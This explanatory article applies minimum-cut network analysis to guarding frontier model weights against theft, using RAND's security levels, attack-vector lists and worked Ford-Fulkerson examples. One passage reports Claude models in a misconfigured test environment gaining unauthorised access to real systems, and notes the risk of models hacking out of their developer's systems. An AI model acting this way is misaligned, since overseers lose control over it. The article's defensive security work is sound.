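# Finding the Smallest Set of Points to Guard Against Theft of Frontier Model Weights

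## What has to be protected, and what would it mean to cut off every way out?

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning model acquires in training. A large language model such as Claude or GPT uses them to calculate its answers, and almost everything it can do depends on their values. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) can fill several terabytes (trillions of bytes). Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep these files secret. A thief has to get them from the machines that hold them to a machine that the company does not control, and there are a limited number of ways to do that.

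Minimum-cut analysis is a method for finding the cheapest set of places at which a defender can block every route by which the weights could be stolen. It comes from the mathematics of networks, in which a cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route between two points. Here the first point is where the weights are stored and the second is the outside world. Security specialists call an unauthorised transfer from the first to the second exfiltration.

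### What a thief gets

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026 the Greek news outlet Protothema put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights needs the computing power, training data and know-how that went into them. According to RAND, a thief who already has the weights needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process, with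 four tokens to about every three words). A hobbyist would still struggle to get enough hardware to hold terabytes of weights in memory, but a state would have little difficulty.

Stealing a model's weights bypasses most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can watch the traffic, close accounts, and run classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. These safeguards run on the developer's machines and are not part of the weights. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only because it was so good at attacking computer systems, but released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs in its broader blocking classifiers. Whoever stole the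 weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A stolen copy includes this training, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

Theft of weights is also harder to undo than theft of access, because a developer can cancel a stolen key but can't delete a file on someone else's disk. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never accessed the weights.

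### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skills behind an operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop. It drew on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies to build the scale.

| Level | Operations that a system at this level should stop | Typical attackers |
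|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
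| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

According to RAND's (2024) press summary of the study, an amateur, at the bottom of this scale, has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software around a model, while the most sophisticated state, at the top, has a more than 80 percent chance.

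The upper levels are less well founded than the lower ones. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, but SL5 only by what one could plausibly claim a system can thwart, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The specialists largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures are already enough against any attacker to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A level is therefore an expert estimate, rather than a measurement, of which attackers a set of measures will stop.

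Since RAND drew up its classes, models themselves have become candidate thieves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) names the risk of the company's own models hacking their way out of its systems alongside the usual risk of weight theft. In July, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in an outside firm's misconfigured test environment, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. No weights left Anthropic, and the models did not have to break out of anything because the internet connection was open. It makes little difference to a cut whether a person or a model is sending the data, because a blocked link stops both, although a model starts out inside the system.

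### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, drawing on Reuters, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, by Gupta, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as telling the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

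Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair complaint about the precision of the rating, but it does less to change the overall picture, because Anthropic's own documents describe nearly the same limits. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes a programme aimed at most non-state attackers. Three groups are out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's definition of SL3 includes insiders, so a programme that stops criminal gangs but does not claim to stop the best-placed employees falls a little short of it, which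 fits what the newspaper's sources said. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report keeps states and sophisticated insiders out of scope and adds that no frontier developer yet meets that bar. OpenAI told the newspaper that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, arguably two. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models are now only of historical interest. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. It also reports that Anthropic is delaying its next training run by at least six weeks and restricting the use of its development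 computers.

But the short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND says that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

### Two ways to read a cut

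RAND lists 38 attack vectors, some of them physical or human, and notes that different kinds of attack can act as independent paths to the weights. A company may defend its main servers very well and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a weaker machine. Spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defence against another. The idea of a cut makes this precise, because a set of blocked links is a cut only if together they leave no route open.

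In a toy example, one data hall holds the weights. Serving machines in the hall use them to answer customers, and research machines use them to run experiments. Both groups of machines reach the internet through the same gateway, and a separate backup line runs from the hall to an outside storage firm. The weights can therefore leave by three routes: through the serving machines and the gateway, through the research machines and the gateway, or down the backup line.

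If the company guards only the gateway, the backup line stays open. If it guards the backup line and the serving machines, the research route stays open. Two sets of links block everything with no link to spare. The first consists of the gateway's internet connection and the backup line. The second consists of the two internal connections to the gateway and, again, the backup line, which no cut can do without because that route has no other link. To choose between the two sets the company needs numbers, and these are invented:

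| Link | Cost of bringing it under control (staff-months) | Capacity (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving machines to gateway | 3 | 20 |
| Research machines to gateway | 2 | 20 |
| Gateway to internet | 8 | 10 |
| Backup line | 4 | 1 |

When links are weighted by the staff time needed to control them, the minimum cut is the set that closes every way out with the least work. Controlling the gateway's internet connection and the backup line takes 8 + 4 = 12 staff-months. Controlling the two internal connections and the backup line takes 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, so the second set is the minimum cut even though it has more links. The gateway's connection takes the most work because all of the hall's ordinary internet traffic crosses it, and a control there has to tell the weights apart from everything else.

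When cuts are measured by capacity, the minimum cut gives the maximum rate at which data can leave the hall. All data leaving the hall must cross every cut, so a thief can't exceed the capacity of the smallest one. The cut through the internal connections and the backup line can carry 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 gigabits per second. The cut through the gateway's internet connection and the backup line can carry only 10 + 1 = 11. A thief who used all three routes at once could therefore take up to 11 gigabits per second, enough to steal two terabytes in about 24 minutes.

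The two readings pick out different links in the same small network, and they rest on different assumptions. The cost reading assumes that a control, once in place, stops the weights, so it suits links that the company can close to them. The capacity reading describes the links as they stand, open, so it suits exits that customers need constantly. If all three controls in the nine-month cut work, nothing gets out, but if all three fail, the wiring still limits the thief to 11 gigabits per second.

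### What falls outside the cut

Both readings need a specific object in a known place, and weights come closer to this than almost anything else an AI company wants to keep secret. RAND chose them as its subject partly for this reason. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, which makes moving multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Few people or programs need to read the file freely. Most uses need only the model's output, so a company can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface between the weights and everyone else. The main complication is that the weights can exist in many copies. A cut has to separate every copy from the outside, so each forgotten copy adds a starting point to the map and perhaps another link to the cut.

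The model's architecture is much less promising to guard in this way. RAND notes that an engineer could leave with it memorised, and that far more people have to know it. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, are even harder to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, concludes that these generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact. They are spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A map of the routes by which an insight could escape would need a link for every meeting and every dinner with a former colleague. Limiting the data rate would not help much, because an insight can fit into a few lines of code. The study's central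 principle is instead compartmentalisation, in which a company limits where the complete insight exists and who needs to know it, so that any one leak reveals less.

Distillation is another way around the cut. It trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but rivals can do it too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, three US security agencies described industrial-scale distillation campaigns by six China-based companies against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok,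 according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

RAND includes distillation in its list of attack vectors because its study covers mimicking weights as well as copying them. A cut around the weights does not stop distillation, because the weights never move. The answers leave through the product's normal output channel, so a control that blocked this traffic would also shut down the product. The volume of traffic would not reveal the campaign either. If an average exchange were 10 kilobytes (an assumed figure), 16 million exchanges spread over thousands of accounts would total 160 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of a two-terabyte set of weights.

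Defences against distillation therefore alter what the answers contain. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and for Fable 5 it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the commentary between the model's actions. According to ai.rud.is, other models that Anthropic trained on the resulting transcripts gained clearly less skill in coding and cyber tasks than they would have from the unaltered text. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. It also expects that stealing the weights will become more attractive as it becomes harder to extract a model's abilities through its answers.

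## How do you draw a developer's systems as a map of routes?

The data hall with its four links was small enough to check by eye. A real developer has training clusters, storage systems, serving machines in several regions, offices and thousands of accounts. Nobody can keep track of all the routes between the weights and the outside from memory, so someone has to draw them.

The map is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each link has a direction, because data that can pass from a storage system to a laptop can't always pass back, and each link can carry numbers such as a cost. Security researchers have drawn these graphs since the 1990s and call them attack graphs. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, sorted 70 types of attack graph, partly by what a point stands for. In an asset-oriented graph, a point is a machine or something else worth protecting. This type of graph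 gives an overview of what an intruder could reach and helps a company divide its network into segments. In a condition-oriented graph, a point is a state of affairs, such as an intruder having user-level access to a particular machine. This type shows which settings make an attack possible, but one machine may need many points.

Weights are files on machines, so a map of their routes starts with assets. The mapping is easiest to understand by looking at a finished map.

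### The example network

In this invented example, a developer keeps weights in three places: a training cluster (T); a checkpoint store (C), which holds copies of models saved during and after training; and an inference fleet (I), the machines that run finished models for customers. The other points on the map are the research network (R), staff laptops (L), an internet proxy (E) that relays the research network's web traffic, a backup site (B), and an API gateway (P) that customers' programs use to send prompts and receive answers. Everything else counts as the outside.

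| Link | Cost (staff-months) | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| T to R | 4 | Researchers inspect training runs |
| C to R | 6 | Researchers load saved models for experiments |
| I to R | 2 | Engineers debug the serving software |
| C to B | 3 | Backup software copies the store's records |
| I to P | 5 | Answers travel to the gateway |
| R to L | 9 | Staff work on the research network from laptops |
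| R to E | 4 | Researchers exchange code and data with websites |
| L to outside | 10 | Staff take laptops home and go online |
| E to outside | 8 | The proxy connects to the internet |
| B to outside | 7 | The backup site has its own internet line |
| P to outside | 6 | Customers receive answers |

The weights can get out by eight routes, six of which run through the research network. One of those six goes from the training cluster to the research network, then to a laptop, then outside.

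The table has no links between T, C and I, although a real developer constantly moves checkpoints from the training cluster to the store and from the store to the inference fleet. These links make no difference to a cut, because the weights are already at both ends. One starting point is more convenient than three, so the usual trick is to add an imaginary point, called the source, with a link of infinite cost to each place that holds weights. A cut of finite cost can't include those links, so if it separates the source from the outside, it must also separate all three places from the outside.

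### Where the weights are

Drawing a real map starts with an inventory of where the weights are held. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, the company's own use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each can hold several copies of the weights, which may be in the memory of accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors or GPUs, that run the model), in checkpoint files, in backups and on removable drives.

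Accelerator memory belongs on the list even though it holds weights only temporarily. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another program on the same machine had left in GPU memory. RAND notes that this data could include weights.

Forgotten copies are harder to list. A research team may have made a local copy that was meant to be temporary, or a training run may have left checkpoints behind. RAND gives cases from other industries. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure test environment, where attackers accessed them. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million people on a laptop, which was then stolen.

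A forgotten copy of the weights can change which links a developer has to control. In the example network, the backup site, B, is supposed to keep code and logs but no weights. The map includes the link from C to B because the same backup software could copy a checkpoint. As long as B has no weights, the developer can close that route by controlling the link from C to B, at a cost of 3. Once somebody backs up a checkpoint by mistake, B becomes a fourth place that holds weights. Controlling the link from C to B no longer protects that copy, so the developer has to control the link from B to the outside, at a cost of 7.

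The inventory is also a regulatory matter in the European Union. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under that chapter's obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

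*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists security measures in an appendix. Signatories keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models, so that they can account for every copy. They set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They explicitly authorise the people and software that need access to the weights, and check these authorisations at least every six months. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the EU's AI Office.

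A company that does all this has much of what it needs for the first two steps of a map, which are to identify the places that hold weights and the people and programs that can read them. The appendix does not require it to map the routes between those places. A registry also lists only registered copies, and an authorisation granted the day after a review can go unchecked for half a year. Under RAND's measures for SL2, the developer either has a mechanism that prevents unregistered copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights are in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees can't simply make another copy.

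### Why privileges belong on the map

The second step is to list who and what can read each copy, including the people with access, the accounts they use, the programs that load the weights, and the administrators who can give others access. A diagram of cables and firewalls doesn't show these privileges, but a privilege alone can be a complete route. In 2023, according to RAND, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' workstations. An access token, which is a digital pass to cloud storage, covered more data than intended. The weights of several frontier models would fit in that much space.

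Maps of privileges are common in ordinary corporate security. Many companies manage their Windows accounts through a Microsoft system called Active Directory. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes how administrators turn its contents into a graph, in which the points are users, computers and groups, and the links are relationships such as membership of a group, administrator rights over a computer, or a user being logged in to it. The idea became more popular after Dunagan, Zheng and Simon described the "identity snowball attack" in 2009. In this attack, an intruder who controls one computer takes over the rights of whoever is logged in there, then uses them to reach more computers and collect more rights. A tool called BloodHound now draws such graphs automatically, and analysing them is standard practice.

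Arrows on an Active Directory map show how an intruder moves towards the most powerful account, while arrows on a minimum-cut map show how the weights move, which is usually in the opposite direction. Suppose an administrator in the example network can read the checkpoint store from a laptop. An Active Directory map would show that right as an arrow from the laptop to the store. The minimum-cut map shows it as an arrow from the store (C) to the laptop (L), because the file would travel in that direction.

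The example network has no such arrow. Adding one would create a route from the store to the laptops to the outside that bypasses the research network and every control on the links into it. A thief who steals the administrator's account gets this route even if no cable runs directly between the store and the laptops.

Some accounts can't read the weights but can change who is allowed to. The safe way to draw such an account is to treat it as already having every right it could give itself. The same applies to an account that can rewrite a firewall's rules, since it can open a link that the network diagram shows as closed.

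Emergency access deserves a separate search. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few individuals may have "break glass" access, for example to all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences, and because some of the departments that have it are not technically skilled. A thief who has the key still needs the encrypted file, and an ordinary link can't represent a step that requires two things at once. A later section covers this problem.

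Outside firms can have privileges too. RAND describes how attackers reached the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to its network. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers and gained access to 366 companies. A login provider like Okta belongs on the map even if it never stores any weights, because its systems control who can read them.

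### Connections and the outside

The next step is to add the network and physical connections. A link belongs on the map wherever data could pass, even where the company doesn't intend it to. A firewall that blocks a connection is a control on that link, so the link stays on the map, and its cost is either zero or the cost of the firewall's upkeep. If the mapmaker left the link off, nobody could see that the cut depends on the firewall. A connection that carries data both ways needs two links, one for each direction.

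Physical routes include removable drives, laptops that staff take home and old disks sent for disposal. These routes can be fast. Someone who carries a two-terabyte drive out of the building every day moves data at an average of about 185 megabits per second, nearly a fifth of the capacity of the data hall's backup line.

The outside is everywhere the developer's controls do not reach. You can draw it as a single point on the map, because a thief needs to reach only one place outside, and the cut is the same whichever place that is.

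Partners that run the model on their own machines are harder to place on the map. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to the company's own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. A partner that meets this standard can go on the map as another place that holds weights, with its own links to the outside. If the developer can neither set nor check a partner's security, that partner is part of the outside. If such a partner already has a copy, there is no cut, because the weights are already outside.

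The EU chapter's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as people, and its appendix includes isolating the environments where models run code. Each of these environments therefore needs its own point on the map, with links to everything a program running there could reach.

### Costs, capacities and machines

Once the links are drawn, each one needs a capacity and an estimate of what it takes to block. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives a simple example of such an estimate, in which an administrator who needs an hour to audit, report and block one link can block eight in an eight-hour day. In that paper, blocking a link means removing access or adding monitoring. For model weights, monitoring should count as blocking only if someone can stop the transfer before too much has left.

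Closing a link that researchers use every day slows them down. The link's cost should include that loss, which may be larger than the cost of the installation work and is hard to estimate. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless far fewer people have access, for example only the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Two competent teams could therefore assign different costs to the same link, so it makes sense to compute the cut with both sets of numbers and see whether the result changes.

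A link's capacity is the rate at which data can pass through its slowest part, whether a cable, a network card or an enforced limit. A privilege has no speed of its own, so its link gets the capacity of the connection the account would use. The example network has only costs, because its first use is to find the cheapest set of links to close.

A control sometimes covers a whole machine or network instead of one link. Suppose that for 15 staff-months the fictional developer could rebuild the research network so that no weights can pass through it. The methods for finding a minimum cut choose links, not points, so the mapmaker splits R into an entry and an exit:

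- The links from T, C and I now end at the entry.
- The links to L and E now start at the exit.
- A new link with a cost of 15 runs from the entry to the exit.

All traffic through the research network R must cross the new link, so cutting that link has the same effect as guarding all of R. The developer pays once for a control that covers all six routes through the network. Splitting also handles limits on capacity. If the equipment inside R can pass at most 10 gigabits per second, the new link gets that capacity, however fast the lines around it are.

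If the mapmaker splits a place that holds weights, such as the checkpoint store, the weights have to start at its entry. Every route out of the store then crosses the link inside it, so a control on the store itself counts. If the weights started at the exit, they would already be past that control. The example network doesn't split any of its points, so the 15 staff-months are not an option there.

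### Checking for missing links

Even a careful team will miss some links, and lists of known attack methods can help find them. RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The last column below lists what to look for on a map for each category.

| RAND's category | Vectors | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Every connection that a machine with weights could use if an intruder controlled its software |
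| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Accounts whose rights lead to the weights, directly or through other accounts |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Login and key-management systems that can open many links |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Forgotten copies, wrong settings and old ways of logging in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software around the weights, and the model's answers |
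| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Drives that move between isolated and connected networks; cables and signals open to eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Server rooms, offices, employees' homes and disk disposal |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Suppliers' hardware, software and access rights |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Employees, investors and partners with legitimate access |

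Only some vectors add a link. A forgotten copy adds a starting point, a stolen password may add a link, and a flaw in a firewall defeats a control on an existing link. Extraction and distillation, two of the AI-specific vectors, use the ordinary route for answers through the API gateway, which is already on the map.

The right map also depends on the attacker. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 vectors likely to be infeasible for every attacker up to and including criminal syndicates and insiders, but feasible for states. A developer aiming for SL3 can leave out links that exist only through those eight vectors, while one aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to draw them. A cut that blocks every route for a criminal group may therefore leave one open to an intelligence agency.

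Anthropic uses a shorter list of six vectors. Four are ways to get in: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, and cloud-hosted systems. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access gains more, and the sixth is the removal of the data. The list follows the course of a theft, so a team can use it to check whether a suspected route is complete, from the first break-in to the removal of the weights. RAND's list is better for finding unusual routes. Anthropic's list includes coercing employees under physical attacks but has no separate entry for bribery or for job candidates planted by a foreign service. These omissions fit the scope of Anthropic's programme, which leaves out sophisticated insiders.

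Anthropic also tested its threat models with outside partners and simulated attacks, but it seems to have learned a lot about its routes from installing a control. When it began to limit the rate at which data could leave the environments that hold its weights, it had to understand how data was flowing out of its internal systems. This is the company's own account and gives no figures, but it suggests that even a leading developer did not fully understand its outbound traffic beforehand. A 2005 survey by Lippmann and Ingols had already listed the difficulty of getting the information needed to build attack graphs as one of the field's limitations, and Wachter found the issues it raised still partly unresolved in 2023.

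No frontier developer appears to have published a map of its own routes. Anthropic's 2025 document describes attack vectors and a selection of more than 100 new controls, but doesn't show which systems connect to which. Developers have good reason to keep such maps secret, because a thief could use one to find where controls are missing. BloodHound, which maps routes through Active Directory, helps defenders decide where to put controls, but attackers also use it to find the shortest path to the most powerful account. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside a company from checking whether its map is complete, which matters because a minimum cut accounts only for the links on the map.

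## How do you find the smallest cut?

The example network has eleven links, and the developer can control each one or leave it alone, which makes 2,048 possible sets of controls. A computer could test every set, discard those that leave a route open and keep the cheapest of the rest. But each additional link doubles the number of sets, and a network with 300 links has more possible sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. A defender with a real network needs a method that finds the cheapest set, and proves it is the cheapest, without testing most of the others.

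Mathematicians at RAND worked one out in the 1950s. It finds the cheapest cut by calculating the largest flow that the network can carry.

### The bottleneck on the Soviet railways

In 1955 T. E. Harris of RAND and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on where air attacks would interrupt rail traffic in the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Pentagon declassified it in 1999 at the request of the mathematician Alexander Schrijver, who describes it in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012). Harris and Ross objected to the usual practice among specialists of treating a railway network as a set of through lines, because trains may still get through by other routes when all of those lines are out of action.

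They drew the network as 44 points joined by 105 links and estimated the capacity of each link. They then found a way to move 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and a set of links, which they labelled "the bottleneck", with a combined capacity of exactly 163,000 tons. The match shows that nobody can move more than 163,000 tons, since all of it has to cross the bottleneck, and that no other cut has a smaller capacity, since the 163,000 tons have to cross that cut too.

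A flow gives each link an amount no larger than its capacity, and at every point between the source and the outside, as much comes in as goes out. Ford and Fulkerson proved in *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956) that the largest flow from the source to the outside equals the lowest total capacity of any cut between them, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

One half of the theorem is easy. Take any set S of points that includes the source but not the outside. The links leading out of S form a cut, and for every flow,

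total flow = (flow on links leaving S) − (flow on links entering S) ≤ (total capacity of the links leaving S).

So no flow can exceed any cut. It is harder to prove that some flow equals some cut. Schrijver's *Paths and Flows* recounts that Elias, Feinstein and Shannon, who published another proof, remarked that communication engineers seemed to have accepted the result for some time without one.

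In the special case where every link counts as one, the smallest number of links that blocks every route equals the largest number of routes that share no link. Menger (1927), in *Zur allgemeinen Kurventheorie*, had already published a version for points as a step in a study of curves, and the version for links came later. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König at first refused to believe Menger's theorem and, by Menger's account, spent a night looking for a counterexample. He found a gap in the published proof, which covered only networks with at least one point between the two ends, and filled it.

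Menger's theorem gives a quick lower limit on the number of controls. In the example network, four routes have no link in common:

- training cluster, research network, laptops, outside (T–R–L–outside)
- checkpoint store, research network, proxy, outside (C–R–E–outside)
- checkpoint store, backup site, outside (C–B–outside)
- inference fleet, API gateway, outside (I–P–outside)

Three controls would leave at least one of these open, wherever the developer put them.

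### What a flow of staff-months means

When the numbers on the links are data rates, the smallest cut limits how fast a thief can move data out. In the data hall from the first section, that limit is 11 gigabits per second. By the theorem, a thief who used the best combination of routes could reach it.

When the numbers are costs, a flow divides each link's cost among the routes that use it, and nothing actually moves. For example, a flow might put 3 staff-months on the route C–B–outside and various amounts on the other routes. The amounts on routes that share a link never add up to more than the link costs. Any cut must include at least one link on every route, so the links in the cut must together cost at least as much as all the amounts combined. A flow of 20 staff-months therefore proves that no cut costs less than 20.

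*On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks* (Dantzig and Fulkerson, 1955) showed that the pairing of maximum flow and minimum cut is an instance of duality in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under linear limits. Each linear programming problem has a partner, and the best solution to one proves that the best solution to the other can't be improved.

### Augmenting paths

Ford and Fulkerson (1957) gave an algorithm for building the largest flow, and it produces the cheapest cut as a by-product. It works as follows:

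1. Start with no flow on any link.
2. Search outwards from the source. The search may cross a link in its own direction if the link has capacity to spare, and in the opposite direction if the link already carries flow.
3. If the search reaches the outside, it has found an augmenting path. Add flow along the path until some link on it has no more to give. Where the path runs against a link's direction, subtract the same amount from that link.
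4. Go back to step 2. Stop when the search can no longer reach the outside.

Going backwards lets the algorithm correct an earlier choice. Suppose a network has two machines, X and Y, and five links that can each carry one unit: source to X, source to Y, X to Y, X to outside and Y to outside. If the algorithm first sends a unit from the source through X and Y to the outside, the source can still send a unit to Y, but the only link out of Y is full. A method that only added flow would stop there, with one unit. The algorithm instead goes from the source to Y, backwards along the link from X to Y, and from X to the outside. This cancels the flow between X and Y, so one unit now travels through X and another through Y.

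The example network needs no such correction. Without the imaginary source at the start of each path, one run of the algorithm goes like this:

| Step | Path | Amount added (staff-months) | Link that fills up | Total flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T–R–L–outside | 4 | T–R | 4 |
| 2 | C–R–L–outside | 5 | R–L | 9 |
| 3 | C–R–E–outside | 1 | C–R | 10 |
| 4 | I–R–E–outside | 2 | I–R | 12 |
| 5 | C–B–outside | 3 | C–B | 15 |
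| 6 | I–P–outside | 5 | I–P | 20 |

In step 2, the checkpoint store could send 6 to the research network, but the link from there to the laptops has a capacity of 9, and step 1 has already used 4. Only 5 can take that link, so the remaining 1 goes through the proxy in step 3.

After step 6, the search starts again from the source and reaches T, C and I. It stops there because all five links leading out of those three points are full: T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B and I–P. Cutting these links takes 4 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 20 staff-months, which equals the flow, so no cut in the example network takes less.

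The same argument works on any map, as Fulkerson (1967) sets out in *Networks, Frames, Blocking Systems*. When the algorithm stops, take the group of points that the last search reached. Every link out of this group is full, because otherwise the search would have crossed it. Every link into the group is empty, because otherwise the search would have gone backwards along it. So the flow out of the group equals the total cost of the links leaving it, and nothing flows back in. Cutting those links therefore costs as much as the whole flow, and since no cut can cost less than a flow, this cut is the smallest.

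A reviewer can therefore check the answer without trusting the software that produced it. The reviewer only needs to confirm that the amounts in the table add up to 20 without exceeding any link's capacity, and that the five links block every route and have a total capacity of 20.

A full link doesn't always belong to the smallest cut. R–L is full after step 2, but the final search never reaches R, and the algorithm could have sent one unit less through the laptops and one more through the proxy. A developer who controlled every full link would spend 9 staff-months on R–L unnecessarily.

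### How long the calculation takes

Every round of the algorithm adds to the flow. If all the costs are whole numbers, each round adds at least 1, so the example could not have taken more than 20 rounds. This limit is too loose to be useful on large networks with large costs, and computer scientists have worked on faster methods ever since.

The fastest known algorithms are guaranteed to take close to the least time any method could need, since every method has to read each link at least once. *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in m^(1+o(1)) time, where m is the number of links. The exponent approaches 1 as the network grows, so doubling the size of a very large network little more than doubles the work. Algorithms from 2022 and 2024 had already reached this speed, but they were more complicated. In October 2026, *Directed Global Minimum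 Cut in Almost-Linear Time* (Fleischmann, Li and colleagues) reached it for a harder problem, in which the two points to separate aren't given in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered that paper's main result.

No AI company has a map large enough to need these methods. In 1955, A. W. Boldyreff worked through a model of a whole railway system in under thirty minutes, using a technique that was designed to need no computer but did not guarantee the best answer. Drawing the map and estimating the costs are the slow parts of a minimum-cut analysis.

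### The costs decide the answer

The cut that takes the fewest staff-months has five links, so it would not be the smallest if the developer counted links instead. Four links are enough to close every route. The links from the research network to the laptops and the proxy (R–L and R–E) close all six routes through R, and one link on each of the other two routes completes the cut. Sixteen cuts have four links, because each of the four routes listed earlier has two places to put the control that closes it. These sixteen take between 21 and 31 staff-months.

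| Cut | Links | Cost (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|
| T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B, I–P | 5 | 20 |
| R–L, R–E, C–B, I–P | 4 | 21 |
| T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B, P–outside | 5 | 21 |
| L–outside, E–outside, B–outside, P–outside | 4 | 31 |

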